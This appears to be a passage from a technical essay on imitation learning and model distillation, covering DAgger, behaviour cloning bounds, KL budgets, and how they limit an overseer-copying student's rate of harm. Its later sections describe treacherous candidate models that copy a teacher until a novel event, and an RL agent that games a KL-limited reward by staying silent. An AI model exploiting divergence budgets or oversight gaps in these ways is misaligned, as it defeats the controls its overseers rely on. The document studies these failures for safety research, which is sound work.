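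Until its first mistake, the student is in exactly the situations the teacher would have reached. Its chance of making a mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most Tε. A run with a mistake can cost at most T more than the teacher's run, so

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T × Tε = J(teacher) + T²ε,

where J is the average total cost of a run.

If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, at most one run in ten contains a mistake, and the average extra cost is at most 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the bound from 10 to 40.

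Actual errors can grow this way too. Suppose a student has to write 0s and 1s alternately, and works out each digit from the one before. After one slip, every digit is wrong until a second slip puts the sequence right again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for the expected number of wrong outputs in a problem of this kind:

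T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

With one slip per 1,000 digits, it gives 4.7 wrong digits in a sequence of 100 and 284 in a sequence of 1,000.

### Training on the student's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues trained a student to steer a kart in a racing game, with a human player as the teacher. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

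Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Record the teacher's runs and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new student.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

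Each round in the racing game added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

In a second test, on the game Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner that could simulate the game exactly, while the student received only features of the game image. A student trained on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's early students also got stuck, but their runs added these situations to the data, labelled with the planner's actions. The best version of DAgger travelled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

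The guarantee for DAgger depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To derive it, Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the student controls the first t steps and the teacher the rest with a run in which the student controls one step more. The two differ by a single student action, so their average costs differ by at most u times the chance that this action is a mistake. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives

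J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate on the student's own runs. If the teacher can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as braking too late did near the wall, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's students has an error rate close to the lowest that any single policy of the same type could achieve on all the collected situations. That rate may still be high if the student is too small to copy the teacher well. The proof also requires a training method that, averaged over the rounds, does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which is a demanding condition for a neural network.

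DAgger also has practical drawbacks. A flawed student has to act, which is acceptable in a game but not in a real chemical plant. The teacher must also have an answer for every situation the student reaches, and a planner may not have one. If the teacher is a slow overseer, each round has to wait for a new batch of its judgments.

### When longer runs need no extra data

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) questions whether this interaction is necessary. It studies students trained only on the teacher's runs with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. Training with this loss raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's actions. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the logarithm for the whole run, so the loss measures how well the student reproduces entire runs.

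A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher is deterministic and designers choose the student from N candidates, one of which copies the teacher exactly. If a candidate departs from the teacher at some point in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n recorded runs all fail to reveal this is at most e^(−pn), as in the calculation for rare failures. So with probability 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the recorded runs has

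p ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

This formula does not depend on the number of steps. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 1%, the student departs from the teacher in at most 0.18% of runs, whether each run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

If a run's total cost is at most R, the average extra cost is at most pR. When a run either succeeds or fails, R is 1, and longer runs need no additional data. When each step's cost can be as high as 1, R equals T, so the bound grows with T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, querying the teacher as DAgger does cannot improve on this bound.

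These results hold only if the set of possible students includes the teacher, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. The student must also share its parameters across all steps, because using a separate policy for each step brings back the extra factor of T. For a teacher that samples its actions, growth with T² can be unavoidable when every step carries a penalty, although a condition similar to DAgger's recovery requirement reduces this to growth with T.

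The bound also depends on the number of candidates, N. A network with 5 million 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that ln N is about 55 million, so the simple formula gives a useful bound only with far more than 55 million runs. Foster and colleagues use finer measures of complexity for large classes of policies.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not increase with the length of the run. The results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut. They still expect interaction with the teacher to help in practice, and suggest that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain when it does.

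### Exponential growth in a stable system

The argument above counts every run in which the student departs from its teacher. A student that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a motor torque, almost never matches the teacher exactly, so p is practically 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially, even in systems where the effects of small disturbances die out.

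A student's small errors can grow even in systems that are stable both under the teacher's control and with no control at all, where the effect of any single disturbance fades exponentially. For some of these systems, the ratio between the student's error in operation and its error on the teacher's runs grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, until the error in operation reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

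The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the student can't tell apart. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the teacher can adjust both. With one choice of the constants, the systems are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x without control | 1.5x + 0.75y | −0.875x + 0.75y |
| Next y without control | −0.75x | 0 |
| Teacher's adjustment to x | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
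| Teacher's adjustment to y | 0.75x | 0 |

In the recorded runs, x is zero whenever this part of the system is active, so the student learns only the teacher's response to y, which is to subtract 0.75y from x in both systems. But in system 1, the term 0.75y keeps x from growing when there is no control. A student that copies the teacher cancels this term, so it also has to respond correctly to x, and the recorded runs contain no information about how to do that.

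Suppose the student adds ax to x. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. For x to shrink, a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. No value of a satisfies both conditions. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, but x still grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step, so an error grows more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps.

To move x away from zero, the full construction adds a region of states where the teacher's action follows a curve too complicated to learn exactly from limited data. Runs that start there have a small error in x after the first step. A student that did nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable on their own, but it would not be copying the teacher.

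The theorem covers students whose average action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, meaning that there are limits on how fast the average action changes from state to state and how fast its slope changes. The student may add random noise if the noise has the same distribution at every state. The theorem applies to any training method that uses only the teacher's runs, and knowing the costs doesn't help.

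Designers who know the system's equations can avoid the problem by considering only students that stabilise the system. The designers in the reactor and converter studies, whose students imitated MPC, knew the equations and could also choose training states well away from the teacher's usual path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are unstable without the teacher. If the student learns only from the teacher's runs, its error can grow in proportion to 2^T, up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy it uses.

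When the system is stable, more complicated students can keep errors from growing. In a simplified version where the state is a single number x, the next state is the student's action plus either 2x or −2x, and the student doesn't know which. A student that alternates between the actions −2x and 2x removes the error within two steps, because one of them cancels the state exactly. A student with a memory could instead infer the sign from the system's first response. The theorem doesn't cover these students because their actions depend on the time or on past states.

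Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the difficult construction. As training continued, the student's error on unseen data from the teacher fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Purely random actions eventually did better than every trained student, because the stable system kept their effects from accumulating.

### Acting in chunks

Robotics engineers often train a student to output several actions at once and carry them all out before it observes the state again (action chunking). In the example above, the student's own feedback causes the instability, so the usual advice that frequent feedback corrects errors doesn't apply here. While the student isn't reacting, a stable system reduces the error by itself.

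Suppose an error shrinks by 10% per step when the student doesn't react to it, and each new decision can triple it. If the student decides at every step, the error can grow by a factor of 2.7 per step. If it decides only every 11 steps, the error is multiplied by at most 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94 over those 11 steps, so it shrinks.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. With long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the teacher's runs, however long the run is. The bound requires that the system be stable without feedback and that the student's actions would stabilise some model of the system, even an inaccurate one.

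One experiment tested chunking on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool, with students trained on 100 of the teacher's runs. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting many actions but observing the state again after each one helped much less. The arm's fast low-level controller tracked the commanded positions, so the system the student controlled was stable. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking was disastrous.

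### Adding noise to the teacher's runs

For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the training data instead. They add random noise to the teacher's actions before the system executes them, but record the actions the teacher intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the teacher's corrections. They combine these runs with ordinary ones because a student trained only on noisy runs may not learn the undisturbed path accurately.

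If the teacher and the system are sufficiently smooth, the student's error in operation is at most proportional to T times its error on the mixed data. The error no longer grows exponentially, and the designers never have to run the student during training.

On the simulated running robot, one round of noisy data worked about as well as DAgger. Larger noise gave better results within limits, and the robot tolerated disturbances of about 0.4 on actions ranging from −1 to 1. But a student trained on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones failed badly.

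Noise could push a real machine past a constraint. A teacher with tightened constraints would stay safe under noise up to its error budget, so the same margin could protect both the data collection and the finished student. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that MPC does not strictly satisfy the smoothness assumption in their proof.

### Distilling language models on their own text

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Tokens are discrete, so the exponential result for continuous actions does not apply directly, but the mismatch between training and use remains. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher or another source wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, as *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) explains.

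On-policy distillation trains the student on text it generates itself. In the standard version, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, the student generates a response, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in it. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This is essentially DAgger with the teacher's probabilities as labels.

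The same mismatch could affect a fast overseer trained to copy a slow one. Suppose the fast overseer supervises a programming agent and wrongly approves one change. Every later request then concerns a program that the slow overseer would not have allowed, so the slow overseer's past verdicts may be a poor guide to those requests. On-policy training data would also include the slow overseer's verdicts on requests that follow such a mistake.

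Distillation usually measures the difference between the two models with a KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) the student's, the two directions are

forward KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

reverse KL = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

Suppose the teacher approves a risky request 0.1% of the time and the student approves it 5% of the time. The forward KL is 0.046 and the reverse KL is 0.148. If the two approval rates are swapped, the forward KL is 0.148 and the reverse KL is 0.046. The reverse KL therefore penalises a student more for doing what the teacher rarely does, while the forward KL penalises it more for omitting what the teacher often does.

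Designers can choose the source of the training text and the direction of the KL separately, although *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) links off-policy distillation to the forward KL and on-policy distillation to the reverse KL.

### A better teacher can make the student worse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) describe DistIL, a method that combines the student's own text with a forward objective. The teacher is the same model given extra information, such as an error message or a correct solution. They ask whether a small training step towards a teacher with a higher average reward always improves the student.

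With the reverse KL, it may not. The following example, similar to theirs, has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 5% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 45% |

The student's average reward is 0.425 and the teacher's is 0.525. An idealised step on the reverse KL takes a weighted average of their log-probabilities, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. If the teacher's weight is 10%, the student's probability of giving the bad answer rises from 20% to about 25%, while its probability of giving the excellent answer rises only from 5% to 7%. The student's average reward falls to 0.410.

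A small step on the forward objective takes a weighted average of the student's and teacher's probabilities themselves. With the same weight for the teacher, the average reward rises to 0.435. DistIL uses the forward cross-entropy, which in any situation equals the forward KL plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small idealised step on this objective raises the student's average reward whenever the teacher's is higher. They assume that the situations stay the same during the step and that the student is flexible enough to move in the teacher's direction.

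Both objectives are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so training on the reverse KL can still end well after some bad steps. The forward guarantee covers only the average reward. In the example, the forward step also raises the frequency of the bad answer from 20% to 22.5%, because the teacher gives that answer more often than the student does. If the bad answer violated a safety constraint, the student would violate it more often even as its average reward rose.

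DistIL also accounts for how early tokens affect later situations. When the student and teacher disagree late in a response, training adjusts the earlier tokens that led there, whereas many existing methods adjust only the token where the disagreement occurs. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which such a method remains at a reward of 1/3, while one that also adjusts earlier tokens reaches 2/5. Their bound on DistIL's long-run shortfall also includes a recovery term, much like DAgger's u.

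Five hours of training on science questions raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, from 47.5% to 76.1% with DistIL and to 73.0% with a method based on the reverse KL. On programming problems, the solve rate was 48.2% with DistIL and 46.7% with the reverse-KL method. The methods also differ in how they treat early tokens, so these results don't isolate the effect of the KL's direction.

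The same study trained models on 738 mathematics problems, each of which a smaller model had failed 512 times in a row. Ordinary training on the correct solutions lowered the models' scores on most benchmarks, while DistIL had the best results on most of them. This favours training on the student's own text, but the solutions were not samples from DistIL's teacher, so the two methods differed in more than the source of the text.

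### Is on-policy data worth the cost?

More direct comparisons are less favourable to on-policy distillation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) distils stronger models into weaker ones, varying the source of the text, the direction of the KL and the learning rate separately. It finds that training on the student's own text is not always better. The direction of the KL strongly affected task performance and training stability, and the learning rate determined how much prior ability the student lost. Some benefits that developers attribute to on-policy data may therefore come from other settings they changed at the same time.

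*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that offline text, which the student writes before training, is often better than fresh text from each new version of the student. As with noisy teacher runs, one round of data from outside the teacher's usual path may be enough.

This could save a slow overseer a great deal of work, because it could judge one fixed set of the student's cases instead of new cases after every update. But scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence about rare mistakes that ruin a long run, and as the student changes, it may start to make mistakes that the fixed set does not contain. The designers would still have to run the finished student and have the overseer judge a sample of the situations it reaches.

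## What would an error budget for a language model limit?

In the reactor study, the error budget limited the difference between two coolant flows to 0.0051. A language model's action is a token, and there is no natural way to subtract "refuse" from "approve". The teacher and student also choose their tokens at random, so even two identical models will often write different texts. Designers can instead compare the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the same text, and an error budget would limit how far apart those probabilities may be.

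An error budget is useful only if it limits how often the student does harm. Suppose a teacher does harm in one run in a million, and a student's KL divergence from it averages 0.0001 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) per token over runs of 1,000 tokens. The student would be a very faithful copy. If the teacher approves a request with probability 60%, a student that approves it with probability 60.7% already differs by about 0.0001 nats.

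### Adding up the tokens

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the KL divergence between whole runs equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 nats.

The reverse KL (student to teacher) averages over the student's texts, while the forward KL (teacher to student) averages over the teacher's and so gives little information about situations that only the student gets into.

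The same sum works for runs in which a user replies or a program returns results. The probability of each reply is a factor in both models' probabilities for the run, so it cancels from their ratio, provided the user or program reacts only to the action and not to which model chose it. Designers can then calculate the divergence without equations for how the user or program behaves. They would need such equations to calculate the tubes that control engineers use. But a tube can stop widening because the controller corrects earlier errors, whereas the KL divergence of a run never falls as the run gets longer. At the same rate per token, the divergence reaches 1 nat after 10,000 tokens.

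Total variation distance is the largest difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for any event. A KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token allows a distance of up to 0.007 at each token. Over 1,000 tokens, these limits sum to 7, which is useless because the distance can't exceed 1. Adding up the KL divergences first and then converting the total gives a better limit.

### From 0.1 nats to a rate of harm

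Let P(H) be the probability that the teacher's run is harmful and Q(H) the probability that the student's is. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence in either direction into a limit on the total variation distance:

|Q(H) − P(H)| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

The student's rate of harm could therefore be up to 22 percentage points higher than the teacher's.

Designers can get a tighter limit by applying the KL divergence to the harmful event itself. Sorting all runs into two groups, harmful and harmless, cannot increase the divergence between the models. If the reverse KL is 0.1, then

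Q(H) ln(Q(H)/P(H)) + (1 − Q(H)) ln((1 − Q(H))/(1 − P(H))) ≤ 0.1.

If P(H) is one in a million, the largest Q(H) that satisfies this is about 1.2%. The forward KL swaps P and Q, so the log ratio for harmful runs is weighted by P(H) and almost vanishes. The constraint becomes approximately −ln(1 − Q(H)) ≤ 0.1, which allows a Q(H) of up to about 9.5%.

A bound on the probability ratio is much stronger. It requires Q(y) ≤ e^0.1 × P(y) for every possible run y. Summing over the harmful runs gives Q(H) ≤ e^0.1 × P(H), or about 1.1 in a million.

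| What the designers know about whole runs | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| KL of 0.1 in either direction, using Pinsker's inequality | 22% |
| Forward KL of 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Reverse KL of 0.1 | 1.2% |
| No run more than e^0.1 times as likely as under the teacher | 1.1 in a million |

These are worst cases, not predictions. The student would reach 1.2% only if all its divergence came from doing harm more often and it otherwise behaved exactly like the teacher. A student that merely prefers different synonyms could have the same divergence and do no more harm than its teacher. The total divergence doesn't distinguish between these two students. If the student did harm in one run in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the teacher, this would account for only 0.00036 of the 0.1 nats.

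A safer teacher doesn't help much either. If the teacher did harm only once in a billion runs, the limit from the reverse KL would fall from 1.2% to 0.7%, and the limit from the forward KL would hardly change. To guarantee that the student does harm at most twice as often as the original teacher, designers would need a reverse KL below about 0.0000004 nats for the whole run, roughly 260,000 times smaller than in the example.

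### When the worst case becomes likely

A student that only imitates has no particular reason to spend its divergence on harm, but a model trained to earn a reward might. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on its reverse KL from a reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that gives the best trade-off:

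q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where p is the reference policy, R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a faulty reward gives 1 to harmful runs and 0 to all others. With the teacher as the reference policy and β = 0.106, training multiplies the odds of harm by e^9.4, or about 12,000. The rate of harm rises from one in a million to 1.2%, and the divergence is 0.1 nats, so training produces the highest rate of harm that the budget allows.

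### Why ratio bounds are hard to establish

A ratio bound has to hold for every text, including those too unlikely to appear in any test. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the student gives it one in ten million, the ratio is 100, but the difference has almost no effect on the training loss. For the ratio over 1,000 tokens to stay below e^0.1, the average factor per token must stay below 1.0001 in every possible text.

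Designers can enforce a ratio by rejecting some of the student's outputs, as speculative decoding does, but then the teacher has to evaluate every draft. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference that needs less compute to keep a chatbot on one subject, such as health. A large model drafts an answer, and a small "guide" model, trained only on texts about the subject, computes the answer's probability without seeing the user's prompt. The system accepts an answer of N tokens if the large model gave it at most 2^(kN) times the guide's probability. After T rejections, it declines to answer.

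In each attempt, the system can return an answer y with at most the probability that the large model drafts it. If y passes the check, this is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability. Over T attempts,

probability of y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

This holds for every prompt, because nothing on the right-hand side depends on the prompt.

The allowance grows with the length of the answer because the ratio between the two models' probabilities can grow with length even when the answer is on the subject. In an example from the paper, the large model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 on the subject and 0.01 off it. For a ten-token answer on the subject, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so a fixed limit of 1.1 would reject the answer, but the rule with k = 1 accepts it. For a ten-token answer off the subject, the guide's probability is 10⁻²⁰, and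 the bound on the answer's probability is about 10⁻¹⁷ per attempt.

That figure is for only one text, and there are far too many unwanted texts to list, so Emde and colleagues evaluate the bound on a finite sample. They calculate that a service handling ten requests per second would need a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep unwanted responses from such a sample to about one a year at most. The guide also can't measure whether an answer suits the prompt, so its bound limits the answer's subject rather than its quality.

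Another approach compares several models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

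Suppose two of three students give a certain harmful answer once in a million times, and someone has tampered with the third so that it gives the answer 10% of the time. With s = 2, the algorithm draws this answer in about 3.3% of rounds but accepts only about three in 100,000 of those draws. It therefore outputs the harmful answer once in a million rounds, the same rate as either safe student. In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The guarantee covers any set of harmful answers, so nobody has to define harm beforehand.

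The drawback is that the algorithm can abstain. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may give high probability to very different answers, in which case the algorithm rarely accepts any. Students of a single teacher should overlap more. If each is within 0.1 nats of the teacher, any two of them share at least 55% of their probability. But they may also share mistakes, and the algorithm can't remove a fault that most of them have. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking how often the algorithm accepts answers and using this record to exclude models that appear unsafe for a task.

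### Asking the teacher when candidates disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtain a ratio bound from the way the student learns. Their student starts with a list of candidate models of the teacher, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the teacher acts. It uses every candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The student's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these candidates assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the student asks the teacher to act.

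For example, if one candidate approves a request with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.7, the student approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. If any serious candidate assigns an action zero probability, the student never takes it unprompted.

As long as the true teacher is among the serious candidates, the student takes each action unprompted with at most the teacher's probability. When it asks, the teacher chooses the action with its usual probability. Together,

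probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × the teacher's probability.

These factors multiply over a run. If the values of θ added up to no more than 0.1 in every run, the total factor would be at most e^0.1, the same ratio bound as in the running example. Establishing this bound would not require comparing the two policies on every possible text.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that queries become rare. If w is the true teacher's prior weight and A the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

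A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The chance that the true teacher ever drops out of the serious candidates is at most α/w, which is 1% when w = 1% and α = 0.0001. But with those values and two actions, the bound on the sum is 4.8 × 10¹⁵, so the student could stay within it while asking at every step for longer than any real system will run.

This weakens the theorem about rare events. The bound on queries holds only on average, and a harmful event might occur in just those runs where the student makes unusually many queries. The resulting limit on harm approaches zero as the teacher's own rate does, but extremely slowly. With the same constants and a run of 1,000 steps, it drops below 100% only for events that the teacher would cause with a probability below e^(−17,000,000), so it guarantees nothing for a harm rate of one in a million.

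The algorithm did far better than this in a small simulation. The teacher works at a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The student had about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the student asked the teacher about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

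The theorems assume that the list of candidates includes an exact model of the teacher. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic, since no computer model of a person will be perfect. Designers must also set α well below the true teacher's prior weight, which they can only estimate. The teacher must remain available indefinitely, although the student needs it less and less.

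### Objections to the result

Other alignment researchers debated the result in the comments on its announcement, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Much of the discussion was about candidates that predict the teacher perfectly until an important moment and then predict something harmful. The algorithm asks the teacher at that moment, which exposes the candidate, but the harmful prediction might come at a different moment for each candidate.

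Paul Christiano described a case with N candidates and N decisions in which the student has to ask about every decision. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person. Cohen accepted the example but considered it implausible as a description of the whole learning process. Most wrong candidates make ordinary mistakes early on, so a few observations would eliminate many of them at once. After that, the number of queries would depend on the treacherous candidates' weight relative to the true one's.

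Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this ratio, and neither had a proof. Christiano argued that if models are a trillion bits long, the true model could easily need 100 more bits than a treacherous one. The treacherous models could then have 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the true one, and a number of queries proportional to that would be unworkable. Cohen expected the difference to favour the true model, because a treacherous one has to compute both what the teacher would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for instance if it generates that part from a compressed description.

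Christiano also pointed out that keeping the risk within a factor 1 + ε of the teacher's requires at least about 1/ε queries. Cohen agreed, but had not proved that any particular number of queries would be enough.

Evan Hubinger first objected that the result assumed the problem away by using a perfect Bayesian learner. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. But Hubinger still thought most of the danger lay in how gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, differs from Bayesian updating. Shah also thought the result mostly did not address the practical difficulties. This matters a great deal for distillation because an ordinary student is a single network, with no list of alternatives to show when it should query the teacher.

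### A limit measured from the wrong policy

A student can also serve as the reference policy for another model. Developers might distil a trusted teacher into a student, then train an agent by reinforcement learning while limiting its KL divergence from the student. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this limit may not stop the agent from doing things the teacher would never do.

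KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can be far from the teacher even if it stays close to a student that closely imitates the teacher. Suppose the teacher never does harm, but the student hasn't seen enough to be certain of this and gives harm a probability of one in a million. The forward KL from teacher to student is then only 0.000001 nats. An agent allowed to diverge from the student by 0.1 nats can still do harm in 1.2% of its runs. If it does, its divergence from the teacher is infinite, because the teacher gives harm zero probability.

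More training data would not necessarily solve this. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian student that gives more prior weight to shorter programs. One possible program copies the teacher until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the agent's reward. If this program is 20 bits longer than the teacher's, it starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of the teacher's program. No data can reduce this ratio before the event, because both programs make the same predictions until then. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to pursuing its reward, and this adds only about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the student, however long it continues. The extra length depends on how simply the event can be described, and even after a very large amount of data, there can still be simple events that have never happened.

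They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played an instructor in a text conversation with a pupil played by Mixtral. It was rewarded when the pupil's replies sounded positive, and its KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to a budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the reward model rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silent turns, after which silence was the natural continuation and added very little divergence.

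With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. But a budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 under Mixtral, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes an instructor who keeps answering a pupil with silence. If so, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral's. When another model compared transcripts, it chose plain Mixtral over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

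In longer conversations with the same total budget, silent turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small average divergence per token is therefore little reassurance. The experiment shows an optimiser finding a simple behaviour that adds little divergence but that people would be unlikely to show. It doesn't show that an agent would do anything catastrophic. Its budgets were also 100 to 200 times the 0.1 nats in the running example, and Mixtral isn't a Bayesian learner.

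Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse, because with a limit of 0.05, an agent could do harm in 5% of runs even if the reference policy were the teacher itself and the teacher never did harm.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the cautious student designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the reference policy. The probability that this student takes a given action without asking for help is never higher than the teacher's, as long as the true teacher remains a serious candidate. The agent's divergence from the student is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the teacher, so limiting the first also limits the second. However, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and no one knows how to build a practical version of such a student. Several separately trained networks might approximate the list of candidates, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues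 are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

### What carries over from control engineering

The guarantees for reactors and vehicles rest on several conditions that language models don't meet in the same form.

| Condition | Reactor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Equations predict the next state | No equations predict what users, programs or markets will do |
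| Measurable safe set | Limits on temperature and concentration | Harm is often a matter of judgment |
| Smoothness | Similar states usually call for similar actions | One word can reverse the right answer |
| Teacher with a margin | Plans within tightened limits | No standard way to calculate a margin |
| Inputs without an adversary | Physics and the operators determine the state | Users can search for a prompt that causes a failure |

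Divergences can partly substitute for knowing the environment's dynamics, because the same dynamics govern the student's runs and the teacher's and so cancel from the ratio of their probabilities. A divergence can therefore limit how much more often the student does harm than the teacher, without anyone having to predict how the harm would happen. But it doesn't measure whether the student can recover from its mistakes. Two students may have the same divergence even if one makes mistakes that the next action can repair and the other makes permanent ones.

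A divergence bound also makes a safe set less necessary, because it applies to every event, whether or not anyone has defined it. But the result is only as informative as the teacher's rate of harm, and measuring that rate requires someone to recognise harm. Reading one answer per prompt isn't enough to measure it. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a model can refuse in the answer testers see and still give a significant probability to harmful continuations, so the paper measures their total probability.

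*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) calculates statistical bounds on this probability for a given prompt. Its algorithm uses the model's internal features to explore the branches most likely to turn harmful, which gives useful lower bounds even when harm is extremely rare. A lower bound can show that a student exceeds its budget, but showing that the student stays within its budget requires an upper bound.

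Language models have hardly any substitute for smoothness. A measured divergence is an average over the test prompts, and nothing comparable to a Lipschitz constant extends it to untested prompts. The certificate of Emde and colleagues covers all prompts, but only because it uses a guide whose output doesn't depend on the prompt.

Whether a margin helps depends on the type of budget. Under a ratio bound of e^0.1, if the teacher does harm in 0.9 runs per million, the student does harm in at most one per million. Under a reverse KL of 0.1 nats, the teacher's rate would have to be below about e^(−100,000) to guarantee the same. Under a forward KL of 0.1 nats, even a teacher that never does harm would not guarantee it. An overseer could still leave an informal margin by refusing borderline requests, in the hope that any requests the student wrongly approves would mostly be borderline rather than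 dangerous, but a KL budget does not ensure this.

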